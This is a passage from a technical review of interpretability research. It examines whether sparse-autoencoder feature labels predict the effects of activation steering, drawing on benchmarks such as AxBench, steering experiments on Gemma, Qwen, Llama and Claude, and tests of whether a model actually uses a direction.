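The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which switch on u₁ and u₂ respectively. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on nothing. No natural input activates u₃. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), an ordinary steering vector. Adding it to either class B activation changes the answer to "A", but not always by the same route. Grant and colleagues add the vector once. Adding it ten times over shows what happens at high strength:

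| Class B activation | Times added | From u₁ and u₂ | From u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 10 | 6.5 | 14 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 10 | 7 | 13 |

At the natural scale, one of the two successes uses a unit that real class A inputs also use. At ten times that scale, about two thirds of the score comes from the idle unit in both cases. From the outputs alone, the direction would seem to work everywhere and have a stronger effect as α increases.

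Grant and colleagues suggest checking for such routes by moving the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. In their example, this cancels the steering through u₃, but it also cancels the steering through u₁, because the average of the two class A activations scores exactly zero. Recording which units fire is a more direct check.

Steering a language model can require a vector far outside the natural range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared steering vectors with the change in activation when a model naturally switches tasks. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length, steering had almost no effect. Replacing the activation at the steered layer with the one from the target task had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it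 at all the remaining layers. The long vectors therefore can't have worked by recreating the model's normal activation at that layer. These results don't show whether the vectors used a pathway the model doesn't normally use or exaggerated an ordinary signal.

### Harmless and misleading departures

Interventions often push activations outside their natural range, and this doesn't by itself invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues examined patching with a mean difference, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. But this result concerns exact equality, so it applies equally to pushes of 0.001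 and 100 and can't be used to tell which pushes are misleading.

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it has no effect on the later layers. For example, changing a number from 2 to 7 makes no difference if later layers use only its sign, even if 7 never occurs with the rest of that activation. A departure is "pernicious" if it switches on a pathway that is inactive for natural activations. It can also cause a change that appears only in some contexts. In an extension of their example, a signal from the context normally has no effect below 1, but once u₃ is active, it changes the answer to a third class at 0.75. An experimenter who tested only prompts with a signal below 0.75 would miss this change.

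Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. An idle pathway undermines a claim about use, but not a claim about steering.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training for moving activations away from natural ones. In a language model, a small penalty reduced these departures without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut the distance to natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and directions trained with smaller departures worked better on new classes. They caution that a shorter distance lowers the risk of using a hidden pathway but does not remove it.

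Another approach is to steer along a curve fitted to natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does this for questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering in a straight line moved the activations far from natural ones, while steering along the curve produced outputs more like the unsteered model's.

Steering might also push an activation out of its natural range only briefly. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate basins, and that later layers pull a disturbed activation back into one of them. The paper proposes that steering works by moving the activation from one basin to another. If so, an unusual push at layer 8 could lead to an ordinary state at layer 16, as seemed to happen with the 800 code vectors.

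## How often labels and steering effects disagree

Absorption, idle pathways and the gap between reading and writing directions explain why a label and a steering effect can disagree, but not how often they do. Two kinds of error need separate counts. In a failed prediction, the label correctly describes the text on which a feature fires, but steering the feature produces something else or has little effect. In a misleading match, steering produces what the label says, but the label is wrong about the text on which the feature fires. Most surveys take a label written from activating text and check it against steered output, so they find failed predictions. Finding misleading matches would also require checking the label against new inputs.

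### Features that detect and features that steer

Arad and colleagues gave each feature an input score and an output score. Both begin with a list ℓ of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction favours most when the model's output step is applied to it directly. For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature and picked the most strongly activating token in each. If T is the set of these tokens, the input score is the share of them that are also in ℓ:

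S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a strong push along the feature. In each run, they found the highest-ranked token from ℓ, with rank r and probability p, and computed

P = (1 − r/V) p

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the difference between the runs:

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

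The rank has little effect on the score for any token near the top. At rank 100 in a vocabulary of 250,000, it multiplies the probability by 0.9996. A high output score therefore means that steering made one of the tokens the feature most promotes a likely next word.

The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. The few features that scored high on both often produced words that accompany the expected ones. For example, steering a feature for "contact" yielded "lenses", and steering one for "missions" yielded "statement".

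A label based on activating text may therefore be accurate for an early-layer feature but a poor guide to steering. But a low output score doesn't prove that the label fails to predict steering, because the list ℓ reflects only the direction's direct effect on the output. On this measure, Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature promoted "lump" and "stalk", so its input score would be about zero and its output score probably low. Yet it steered the model towards the tower. The scores may therefore overstate the disagreement in middle layers, where Anthropic also steered Golden Gate Claude.

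Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, a steered continuation of up to 20 tokens contained about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the list ℓ on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. Some of the gain arises because the output score and the measure of success use the same list. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features, which suggests that many failed predictions come from features that have little effect on the next word rather than from features that steer towards the wrong topic.

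### Labels written from outputs

Labels based on outputs might predict steering better than labels based on inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of writing output-based labels in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The second clamps the feature while the model reads 32 random snippets of text and lists the tokens whose scores change most, so it includes the effect of the later layers. In both cases, a language model turns the list into a label.

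They compared these labels with ordinary ones on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. Each label faced two tests:

- Input test: a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five.
- Output test: the researchers steer the feature and two random others. A judge reads the label and the three sets of steered texts, and the label passes if the judge picks the right set.

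Labels from activating text generally did better on the input test, while labels from outputs did better on the output test. On the output test for SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set for 49.2% of labels from activating text, 56.5% of labels from favoured tokens, and 54.9% of labels from changed scores, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. If the judge guesses whenever a label doesn't help, labels from activating text identified the steered output for only about 24% of features, and labels from favoured tokens for about 35%.

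These percentages are rough estimates of how often a label predicts the effect of steering. They could be too low, because steering a correctly labelled feature may have too little visible effect for the judge to recognise. They could also be too high, because the alternatives were random features and an approximate label could easily pass. For example, a judge given the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would probably pick the output of a transit feature over text about apologies or commas.

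Labels based on both what activates a feature and what amplifying it promotes did best on both the input and output tests in most comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, a feature fires on sentences about competition in business and social life, and amplifying it promotes words about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "business competition" would fail the output test and the label "war" might fail the input test, because each correctly describes only one side of what the feature does.

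The input test follows earlier work on neurons, the individual units of a model's MLP layers. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these labels, all from the 0.6% with the best scores. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired. The paper treats the label as the predictor, so it calls the first figure precision and the second recall. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but fired on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

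A high score was weak evidence that a label was accurate, because the scoring used only five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is only about 0.5%. The label can therefore get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't fire on 2001. Among the 300 labels, the correlation between GPT-4's score and accuracy on the new test was −0.1.

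Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. For a neuron labelled "years", they could take the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value on a prompt about another year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. This method, activation patching, gives evidence about whether the model uses the neuron, but a single neuron may contribute too little to change an answer. The study shows that even highly rated labels can be wrong about which inputs activate a neuron, but not how often steering would have made such labels look right.

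### AxBench and the dispute over sparse autoencoders

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured detection and steering for the same concepts. They took 500 labels from the Neuronpedia catalogue for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For every label, a language model wrote texts that contain the concept and near misses that use a related word in another sense. The detection score is the chance that the detector rates a text with the concept higher than one without it. The steering score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, a measure Louapre later used.

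| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature that has the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The detection scores are more informative about labels than the usual summary of these results, which is that SAEs steer worse than simple alternatives. Chance is 0.5, so a score of 0.695 means that many features are poor detectors of what their labels name. Another feature in the same SAE usually fits the label better, but steering with that feature didn't help. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than either feature. This is what we would expect if the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best direction for steering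 toward it.

A steering score can be low even when the label correctly predicts the effect. If steering makes the model write about the right concept but ignore the instruction, the score is zero because it is a harmonic mean. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on Gemma 2 9B using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported. However, their run without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, also higher than AxBench's results. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this difference. Compared with their unselected run, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21%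 at layer 31, so much of the threefold gain did not come from selection.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench by changing the labels as well as the features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for a tag whose posts closely matched the posts on which the feature fired often. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, required an output score of at least 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with these features fell short of prompting but came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums.

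Removing the minimum output score changed the results only modestly, so features chosen by their inputs alone steered well towards the topics in their new labels. Choosing better detectors didn't help in AxBench, but that study changed something different. Wu and colleagues kept the catalogue's labels and looked for a better feature for each one. Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any label that no feature matched, and the tags they kept were common, simple topics. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the better steering was partly due to easier topics.

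Easier topics don't explain everything. Steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for mentioning the concept, the only one that depends on the label. And when the selected features kept their original catalogue labels, they still steered better than random features did. So a label that has passed a strict test on inputs seems to predict steering reasonably well, at least among the 50 best matches on a forum. The study can't show how the thousands of other features would do. The researchers also used steering results from layer 32, but not layer 17, to tune the matching procedure.

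In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared them as whole SAEs. They measured how well a language model could use each SAE's labels to predict which new texts would activate its features, then ran AxBench's steering test. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the more accurate labels also steered better. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in SAEs with about 50 active features per token and disappeared in those with 520 or more.

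They next selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Average steering scores more than doubled in all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B. But their correlation with label accuracy fell to 0.08, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The selection measure ignored the labels, but the judge scored the output against them, so the higher scores again suggest that many features fail the steering test because their effects are weak. Part of the gain may come from using steering scores to choose the subset of features for each SAE. The correlations compare SAEs rather than individual features, so they can't show whether the best-labelled feature within an SAE steers best.

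### Side effects in Claude

The surveys score thousands of features with one or two numbers each. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked more closely at 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, steering each with factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell little between −5 and 5 and sharply outside that range. If these factors are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the clamp that made Claude claim to be a bridge was well outside that range.

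Within the usable range, some effects matched the labels. Steering a feature labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, while steering a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced those answers by 47%. Steering a feature for multiple perspectives and balance lowered bias scores for age, disability and other categories.

Other effects were harder to predict:

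- The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. The pro-life feature did not appear to fire on text about immigration.
- A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10%. It also increased age bias by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily fire in contexts about age.

Going by the labels, the immigration feature should have had the larger effect, but it did not. The gender result is less clear because a label such as "gender bias awareness" doesn't indicate whether strengthening the feature should make answers more or less biased. Anthropic notes that its labels capture topics, not the direction of an effect, and suggests that the steered model may have overemphasized gender.

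Off-target effects are also weak evidence that a feature represents something other than its label. Views on abortion and immigration go together in ordinary text, so steering a correctly labeled pro-life feature might still shift a model's answers on both. In preliminary tests, written instructions had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of steering. With 29 features and 11 types of bias, a surprising effect could appear in any of more than 300 combinations, and the estimates were noisy because each used ten sampled answers per question.

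### A disclaimer feature that stops disclaimers

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, whose steering effect contradicts its label. The passages that activate the feature most strongly contain phrases in which the model denies having personal thoughts or emotions, so it was labeled "AI self-disclaimer". The experimenters asked eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", sampled 12 answers to each at every steering strength, and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

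| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature made disclaimers rarer and then eliminated them, whereas a feature that produces disclaimers should produce more of them when amplified. At +500, many answers switched to a contemplative voice, with the model describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000, it repeated phrases in the same style.

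The unsteered rate of 87.5% left little room for an increase. Eight other introspective questions left more room, with disclaimers in only 23% of unsteered answers, but the rate still fell to 2% at +500.

At a steering strength of −1000, disclaimers nearly disappeared, as expected from the label. Someone who had tested only suppression would have counted this as confirmation. Testing both signs and several strengths exposed the problem because the label implied a clear prediction for each, and some of those predictions were wrong.

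Steering Qwen produces a contemplative voice but often damages the text. At +500, 12 of the 96 answers had no repeated five-word runs and a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The rest tended to repeat phrases, but a standard check for repetitive or very short text flagged none of them. Steering studies that rely on such checks may therefore be counting damaged text as success. The style did clearly change, with words associated with introspection rising from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

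A feature in Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner result. Its label is also "AI self-disclaimer", with an added reference to comparisons with humans. Steering it at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of the answers were still intact. The drop in disclaimers agrees with the label, because the steering was negative. The label doesn't cover the switch to "we", so it is better described as incomplete than as wrong. The test covered only three prompts, with 12 answers to each.

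The paper doesn't estimate how common such switches are. A screen of 50 Qwen features, with 12,000 generated answers, found one candidate, which the experimenters rejected after reading its outputs. This is weak evidence that switches are rare. At the strengths that change Qwen's style, its text is already breaking down, so a coherent switch could hardly appear. The screen also flagged features whose typical words became less frequent, so it missed even the disclaimer feature, whose typical words became more frequent. The experimenters labelled features only from the model's own answers in their study, and a wider choice of text might have produced a better label.

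### Averages that hide reversals

Even when the average effect of steering agrees with a label, steering may have the opposite effect on some prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a note on an online forum, describes steering a model on a set of questions about gun rights. The average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly with steering strength, but the results for individual questions varied much more, and steering worked in the opposite direction for a significant fraction of them.

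The arithmetic is simple. If a share q of prompts falls by b and the rest rise by a, the average change is

(1 − q)a − qb

If 70% of prompts rise by 20 percentage points and 30% fall by 20, the average rises by 8 points, and the label is wrong about the direction of the effect for three prompts in ten. The average also rises by 8 points if every prompt rises by 8, but then the label is right about the direction every time.

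The note's other example comes from the name-prediction task that Makelov and colleagues also used. An SAE feature seemed to matter for the whole task, but it was involved only when the names appeared in one of their two possible orders. Reporting the spread of effects along with the average would reveal such cases, though not their cause. The note's author warns that trying explanations for the spread until one fits would itself produce false findings.

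An overall score can also hide side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering intended to reduce social stereotyping in models before and after fine-tuning. The steering suppressed stereotyped answers before fine-tuning, as intended, but afterwards it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a single feature's effects vary widely between contexts. They removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts where it was active and recorded how every token's score changed. In all three types of SAE they tested, the changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. Features linked to facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects with some structure, usually spread over several directions. Features that were active while the model copied words or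 followed rules from the prompt had mostly scattered effects.

This makes sense for a feature that helps the model repeat an earlier word. It will favour "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in the next, so no topic label can describe its output. The feature could have a good label, such as "copying from earlier in the text", and still fail a test that expects a fixed set of words. These experiments removed features at their natural strength. Strong pushes may have more uniform effects, because the prompt matters less as the push grows, but that uniformity would be weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text.

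### The rate of misleading matches

None of these studies reports how often steering matches a label that is wrong about inputs. Separate pass rates for the two tests aren't enough to calculate this. If 70% of labels pass an input test and 50% pass an output test, the labels that pass only the output test could be anywhere from 0% to 30% of the total. Between 0% and 60% of the labels that steering appears to confirm would therefore be wrong about inputs. Narrowing this range requires both test results for each feature.

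The closest evidence comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who wrote labels from outputs and then tested them on inputs. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 71.2% of labels written from favoured tokens and 74.0% of labels written from changed scores passed, compared with 85.6% of labels written from activating text. If a useless label would pass about half the time by chance, a pass rate of 71.2% means that only about 42% of the labels indicated when the neuron fires. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, labels written from both kinds of output evidence passed 53.1% of the time, while labels written from activating text plus either kind passed about 67% of the time.

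So someone who labels a feature from its steering effects will often describe its inputs badly. It is uncertain how badly, because these pass rates include labels that would also have failed the output test. The input test is lenient too, because it requires only that the feature activate more on average for sentences that fit the label. For example, a feature for all string instruments would pass with the label "violins". But output evidence carries some information about inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels to find text that activates features that had seemed inactive.

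Feature absorption rates estimate how common one narrow kind of misleading match is. The standard SAE of Bussmann and colleagues had an absorption rate of 0.49 for first letters. But nobody has measured steering on those features, and first letters may not be typical of other concepts.

AxBench could give a broader estimate because it scores the same features on both detection and steering, but its main results are averages over concepts. On average, features that detected their concept poorly steered about as well as features that detected it well, but both groups steered too weakly for this to be more than a hint. A direct count would take the features whose output clearly mentions the labelled concept and find the share with a detection score close to 0.5. This count would be stricter than the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues because AxBench's test texts include near misses.

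## Tests that show whether the model itself uses a direction

Comparing steered output with the inputs that activate a feature can expose a misleading match, but it doesn't test the label's claim that the model uses the feature. A feature can activate on all the inputs its label describes while the model relies on something else.

### What it takes to represent a concept

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input:

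- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding takes these from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

The information condition holds if a probe can predict the property from activations on new inputs. To test the use condition, the experimenter removes the information, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks that the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model is given "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. A change to 99% for "was" and 1% for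 "were" might also be worse, but it would not show that the model had been using information about whether the subject was singular.

Misrepresentation helps explain a model's mistakes. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, the language model BERT rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activation so that it represents the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

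*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, misrepresentation. It also objects to defining representation relative to one task, because this makes the claims less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes conditions close to information and use but treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes.

A steering test does not show that a direction carries information about a feature or that the model itself uses the direction. A probe can show that the information is present, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this does not show that the model depends on it.

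### When it is enough to name a direction by its effects

One could reply that a direction's label should depend on its effects. The later layers' response to d is part of the model's own processing, whereas the encoder of a sparse autoencoder is a researcher's tool. Harding notes that some philosophical accounts emphasise what the consumer of a representation does with it. On this view, if pushing activations along d makes the later layers produce text about lighthouses, "lighthouses" is a fair name for d. Labels written from outputs follow the same idea, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes them as the proposed repair for labels that fail causal tests.

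A label is good enough for controlling a model if it predicts the steered output over a stated range of strengths and prompts. For example, "promotes bridge text" means only that steering with the direction produces text about bridges, which can be true even if the model never uses that direction for bridges.

A direction that works for steering may not be suitable for other purposes. Monitoring when the model is processing a topic requires a direction that varies with that topic in ordinary text. Explaining an answer, or removing information about a subject from the model, requires a direction that the model itself uses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* therefore recommends separate tests for monitoring and steering.

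The later layers' response to d is also weaker evidence that the model uses d when the push is very strong. The later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers produce. If no text produces that much d, their response to it has never served any purpose in the model.

### How far a successful steering test should move the odds

Suppose that a direction has the label "lighthouses" and that there are two possibilities. Either the label is right, or the direction is an unused lever, which can produce lighthouse text although the model doesn't use it to represent lighthouses. By Bayes' rule,

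odds after = odds before × P(result | label right) / P(result | unused lever)

In an invented example, steering succeeds 90% of the time when the label is right and 60% of the time when the direction is only a lever, since some levers are too weak for a given test. A success multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who thought the label had a 50% chance of being right should now give it 60%. Someone who started at 80%, because the feature fires on the right passages, should move to about 86%.

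With these numbers, a failure tells us more. It multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which takes an even chance down to 20%.

Repeating the test on ten prompts does not multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, because a direction that works on one prompt will probably work on the next for the same reason. Searching for a good steering strength weakens the evidence further. If a researcher tries three strengths with independent chances of success and reports the best, the probabilities of a success become 99.9% and 93.6%, so a success raises the odds by a factor of only 1.07.

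A test is much more useful when the two hypotheses predict different results. Suppose a researcher removes the direction while the model reads ordinary passages about lighthouses, then asks the model questions about them. Suppose the answers get worse 70% of the time if the label is right, but only 5% of the time if the direction can steer the model but the model doesn't use it itself. Starting from a 50% probability that the label is right, worse answers would multiply the odds by 14 and raise the probability to 93%. Unchanged answers would lower it to 24%.

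### Firing on all the relevant inputs and no others

Checking where a feature fires is the easiest of these tests. A careful version includes near misses and also looks for relevant passages where the feature does not fire. Passing the test rules out labels that are true only of outputs, such as "apologies" for a feature that fires on broken vases. It also rules out mistakes like the one in the hypothetical lighthouse example, where the feature got its name from website footers.

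A feature can pass the test even if the model never uses it, and can fail even if the model uses its direction. For example, the "starts with S" feature fails on "short" because of feature absorption. Measuring d · h without the encoder helps show whether the concept is missing from the activation or only from the feature.

### Removing or adding the natural amount

Let m again be the average activation on texts about a topic minus the average on other texts. The usual difference between the two kinds of text along d is m · d. As with patching, adding that amount to a text about something else changes the log-probability of the topic by about

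(g · d)(m · d)

where g is the gradient. Subtracting it from a text about the topic should lower the log-probability by a similar amount, although g varies between texts. Ablation and steering at natural strength therefore test the same thing from opposite sides.

Both factors must be nonzero. An ordinary steering test measures g · d, and a detection test is closer to measuring m · d. The hypothetical lighthouse feature would fail because m · d is about zero.

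Even when the model uses a direction, the natural effect can be small. Suppose g · d is 0.05 and m · d is 4. The natural difference adds 0.2 nats, which raises the topic's probability by 22%, while a push of 40 adds 2 nats and multiplies the probability by about seven. A researcher who counts mentions of a rare topic would need very many answers to detect a 22% rise, so it's better to compare the model's probabilities directly.

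*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar limit in its definition of a valid intervention, which requires edits to a concept to stay within the range of observed activations. An amount that is natural for d alone can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the activation, such as a strong bridge signal in a soup recipe. A direction trained to change the output can also pass this test because of the patching illusion, so the test is more reliable for directions that were not trained that way.

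Removing a direction may damage other information in the activation. Harding suggests training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions stay roughly the same after the removal, using random edits of equal size as a baseline. Worse output on inputs where the property could not matter is also a warning sign.

### Features that can stand in for one another

Ablation can miss a direction that the model uses. Suppose a model writes about the bridge whenever either of two directions reaches a certain value, and ordinary text about the bridge raises both that far. Removing either direction alone changes nothing because the other is enough, so two single ablations would suggest that the model uses neither, even though removing both stops it from writing about the bridge.

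*Steering grids* reports something similar for three features in Qwen3-1.7B, labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Their directions are close to perpendicular, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.24. The experimenters subtracted 500 along one direction at a time while the model wrote a tomato soup recipe, explained a car engine and described how to change a tyre, and the answers stayed intact. When they subtracted 500 along all three at once, the recipe kept its layout but sometimes had meaningless codes instead of quantities, and the engine explanation kept repeating "high-pressure".

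The combined push is 1.91 times as long as each single one, so its length might explain the damage. The experimenters therefore compared it with other pushes of about the same length, and counted answers with placeholder codes over the practical tasks and three open-ended questions:

| Push | Length | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 955 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
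| Five other sets of three features | About 955 | 0 of 360 |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |

Neither the length of the push nor the number of features explains the codes. The other sets of features still damaged the text. Between 8% and 54% of their answers looped or otherwise failed a standard check, compared with 4% for the original three. The original set differs in the kind of damage it does, but there are only seven cases. Its advantage over the philosophy feature alone is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

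The results differ in Llama 3.1 8B. When the experimenters subtracted three of its features together, 20.8% of answers to the practical tasks failed the standard check. When they subtracted one feature with a push of the same length, 12.5% failed and vocabulary variety fell by a similar amount, so the length of the push may explain much of the difference in this model. With random directions, 0% failed.

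These experiments show that subtracting several directions together can do harm even when subtracting each one alone does not. They don't show that the model uses the three directions when it writes recipes. Subtracting 500 at every token does more than remove what the features contribute, because it also pushes the activation backwards where they are inactive. A cleaner test would set the features to zero only where they are active, first one at a time and then together.

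It is hard to choose which features to remove together. If 300 features are active on a token, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three, so a researcher has to guess, for instance by choosing features with similar labels or similar effects. Finding no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not use a direction.

### Choosing a fair control

Steering with a random direction of the same length tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect. Random pushes can themselves change the output. In *Steering grids*, random pushes of length 1,000 cut the variety of Qwen's vocabulary by about a third. Random directions may also be too easy to beat, because they do not resemble the directions in which real activations vary.

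Randomly chosen features that are active on the same text make a harder comparison. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues used them in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), an audit of two small Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They looked for features whose activations predict wrong answers and screened out many that depended on the prompt's format, the order of the answers or the answer letter. They then edited 55 features one at a time on questions where each was active. They set each feature to zero, set it to its mean or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations.

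The margin is the score of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The table shows the average size of the change in the margin, whether it rose or fell.

| Tokens edited | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| The answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 |
| The last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The selected features had larger effects than the controls on the question and options but smaller effects at the last token. The controls did not exactly match the selected features in how often they fired or how large the edits were. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edit and its context, a clear difference remained only for the options.

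A larger effect on the margin also didn't mean that the features caused errors. Edits to the selected features across the question and options turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The direction of the effect was unstable when the researchers reordered the answers or reformatted the prompt. If a feature represented "this answer is wrong", changing it should affect correctness in a consistent direction.

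Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested features chosen by an existing method for detecting hallucinations. Editing these features changed the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average, far more than either group in the table. But 95.5% of the features in the method's classifier failed the screening for format and similar influences, and the edits did not correct significantly more answers. The comparison is uneven because these features were active on about 58% of inputs and the other groups on about 0.13%. Still, a direction can have a large effect because it carries the format of the question.

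Matched controls have a more basic limit, which is that they can't distinguish a direction the model uses from an unused lever, meaning one that changes the output when steered but that the model doesn't use itself. An unused lever should also beat random directions at producing its topic, so passing the control shows only that the choice of direction matters to the output. Madsen and colleagues cite a stricter comparison, in which sparse autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones on tests of probing and causal editing.

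### Predictions that rival labels do not share

A researcher can list plausible rival labels before the experiment and look for a result that only one of them predicts. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passed such a test when clamping it changed an answer from 2 to 3.

The same test could work for the bridge feature. Suppose a prompt describes the Brooklyn Bridge without giving a date and asks what year the bridge opened. The model should answer 1883. The researcher then removes the natural contribution of the Brooklyn Bridge features and adds a natural amount of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If later layers use that feature to identify which bridge the text is about, the answer should move towards 1937. The labels "San Francisco landmarks" and "phrases that contain 'Golden Gate'" don't predict any particular year. There is also little reason to expect 1937 if the feature is a direction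 that favours words such as "bridge" and "fog" when added but that the model itself doesn't use. Because the year often appears near the bridge's name, several questions of this kind would be more convincing than one.

Harding's condition about misrepresentation suggests another test. A researcher would look for passages about the Bay Bridge where the model answers questions as though the passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the Golden Gate feature fires on those passages, reducing it should correct some of the answers. The model makes these mistakes without steering, so a direction it doesn't normally use would not explain why they disappear.

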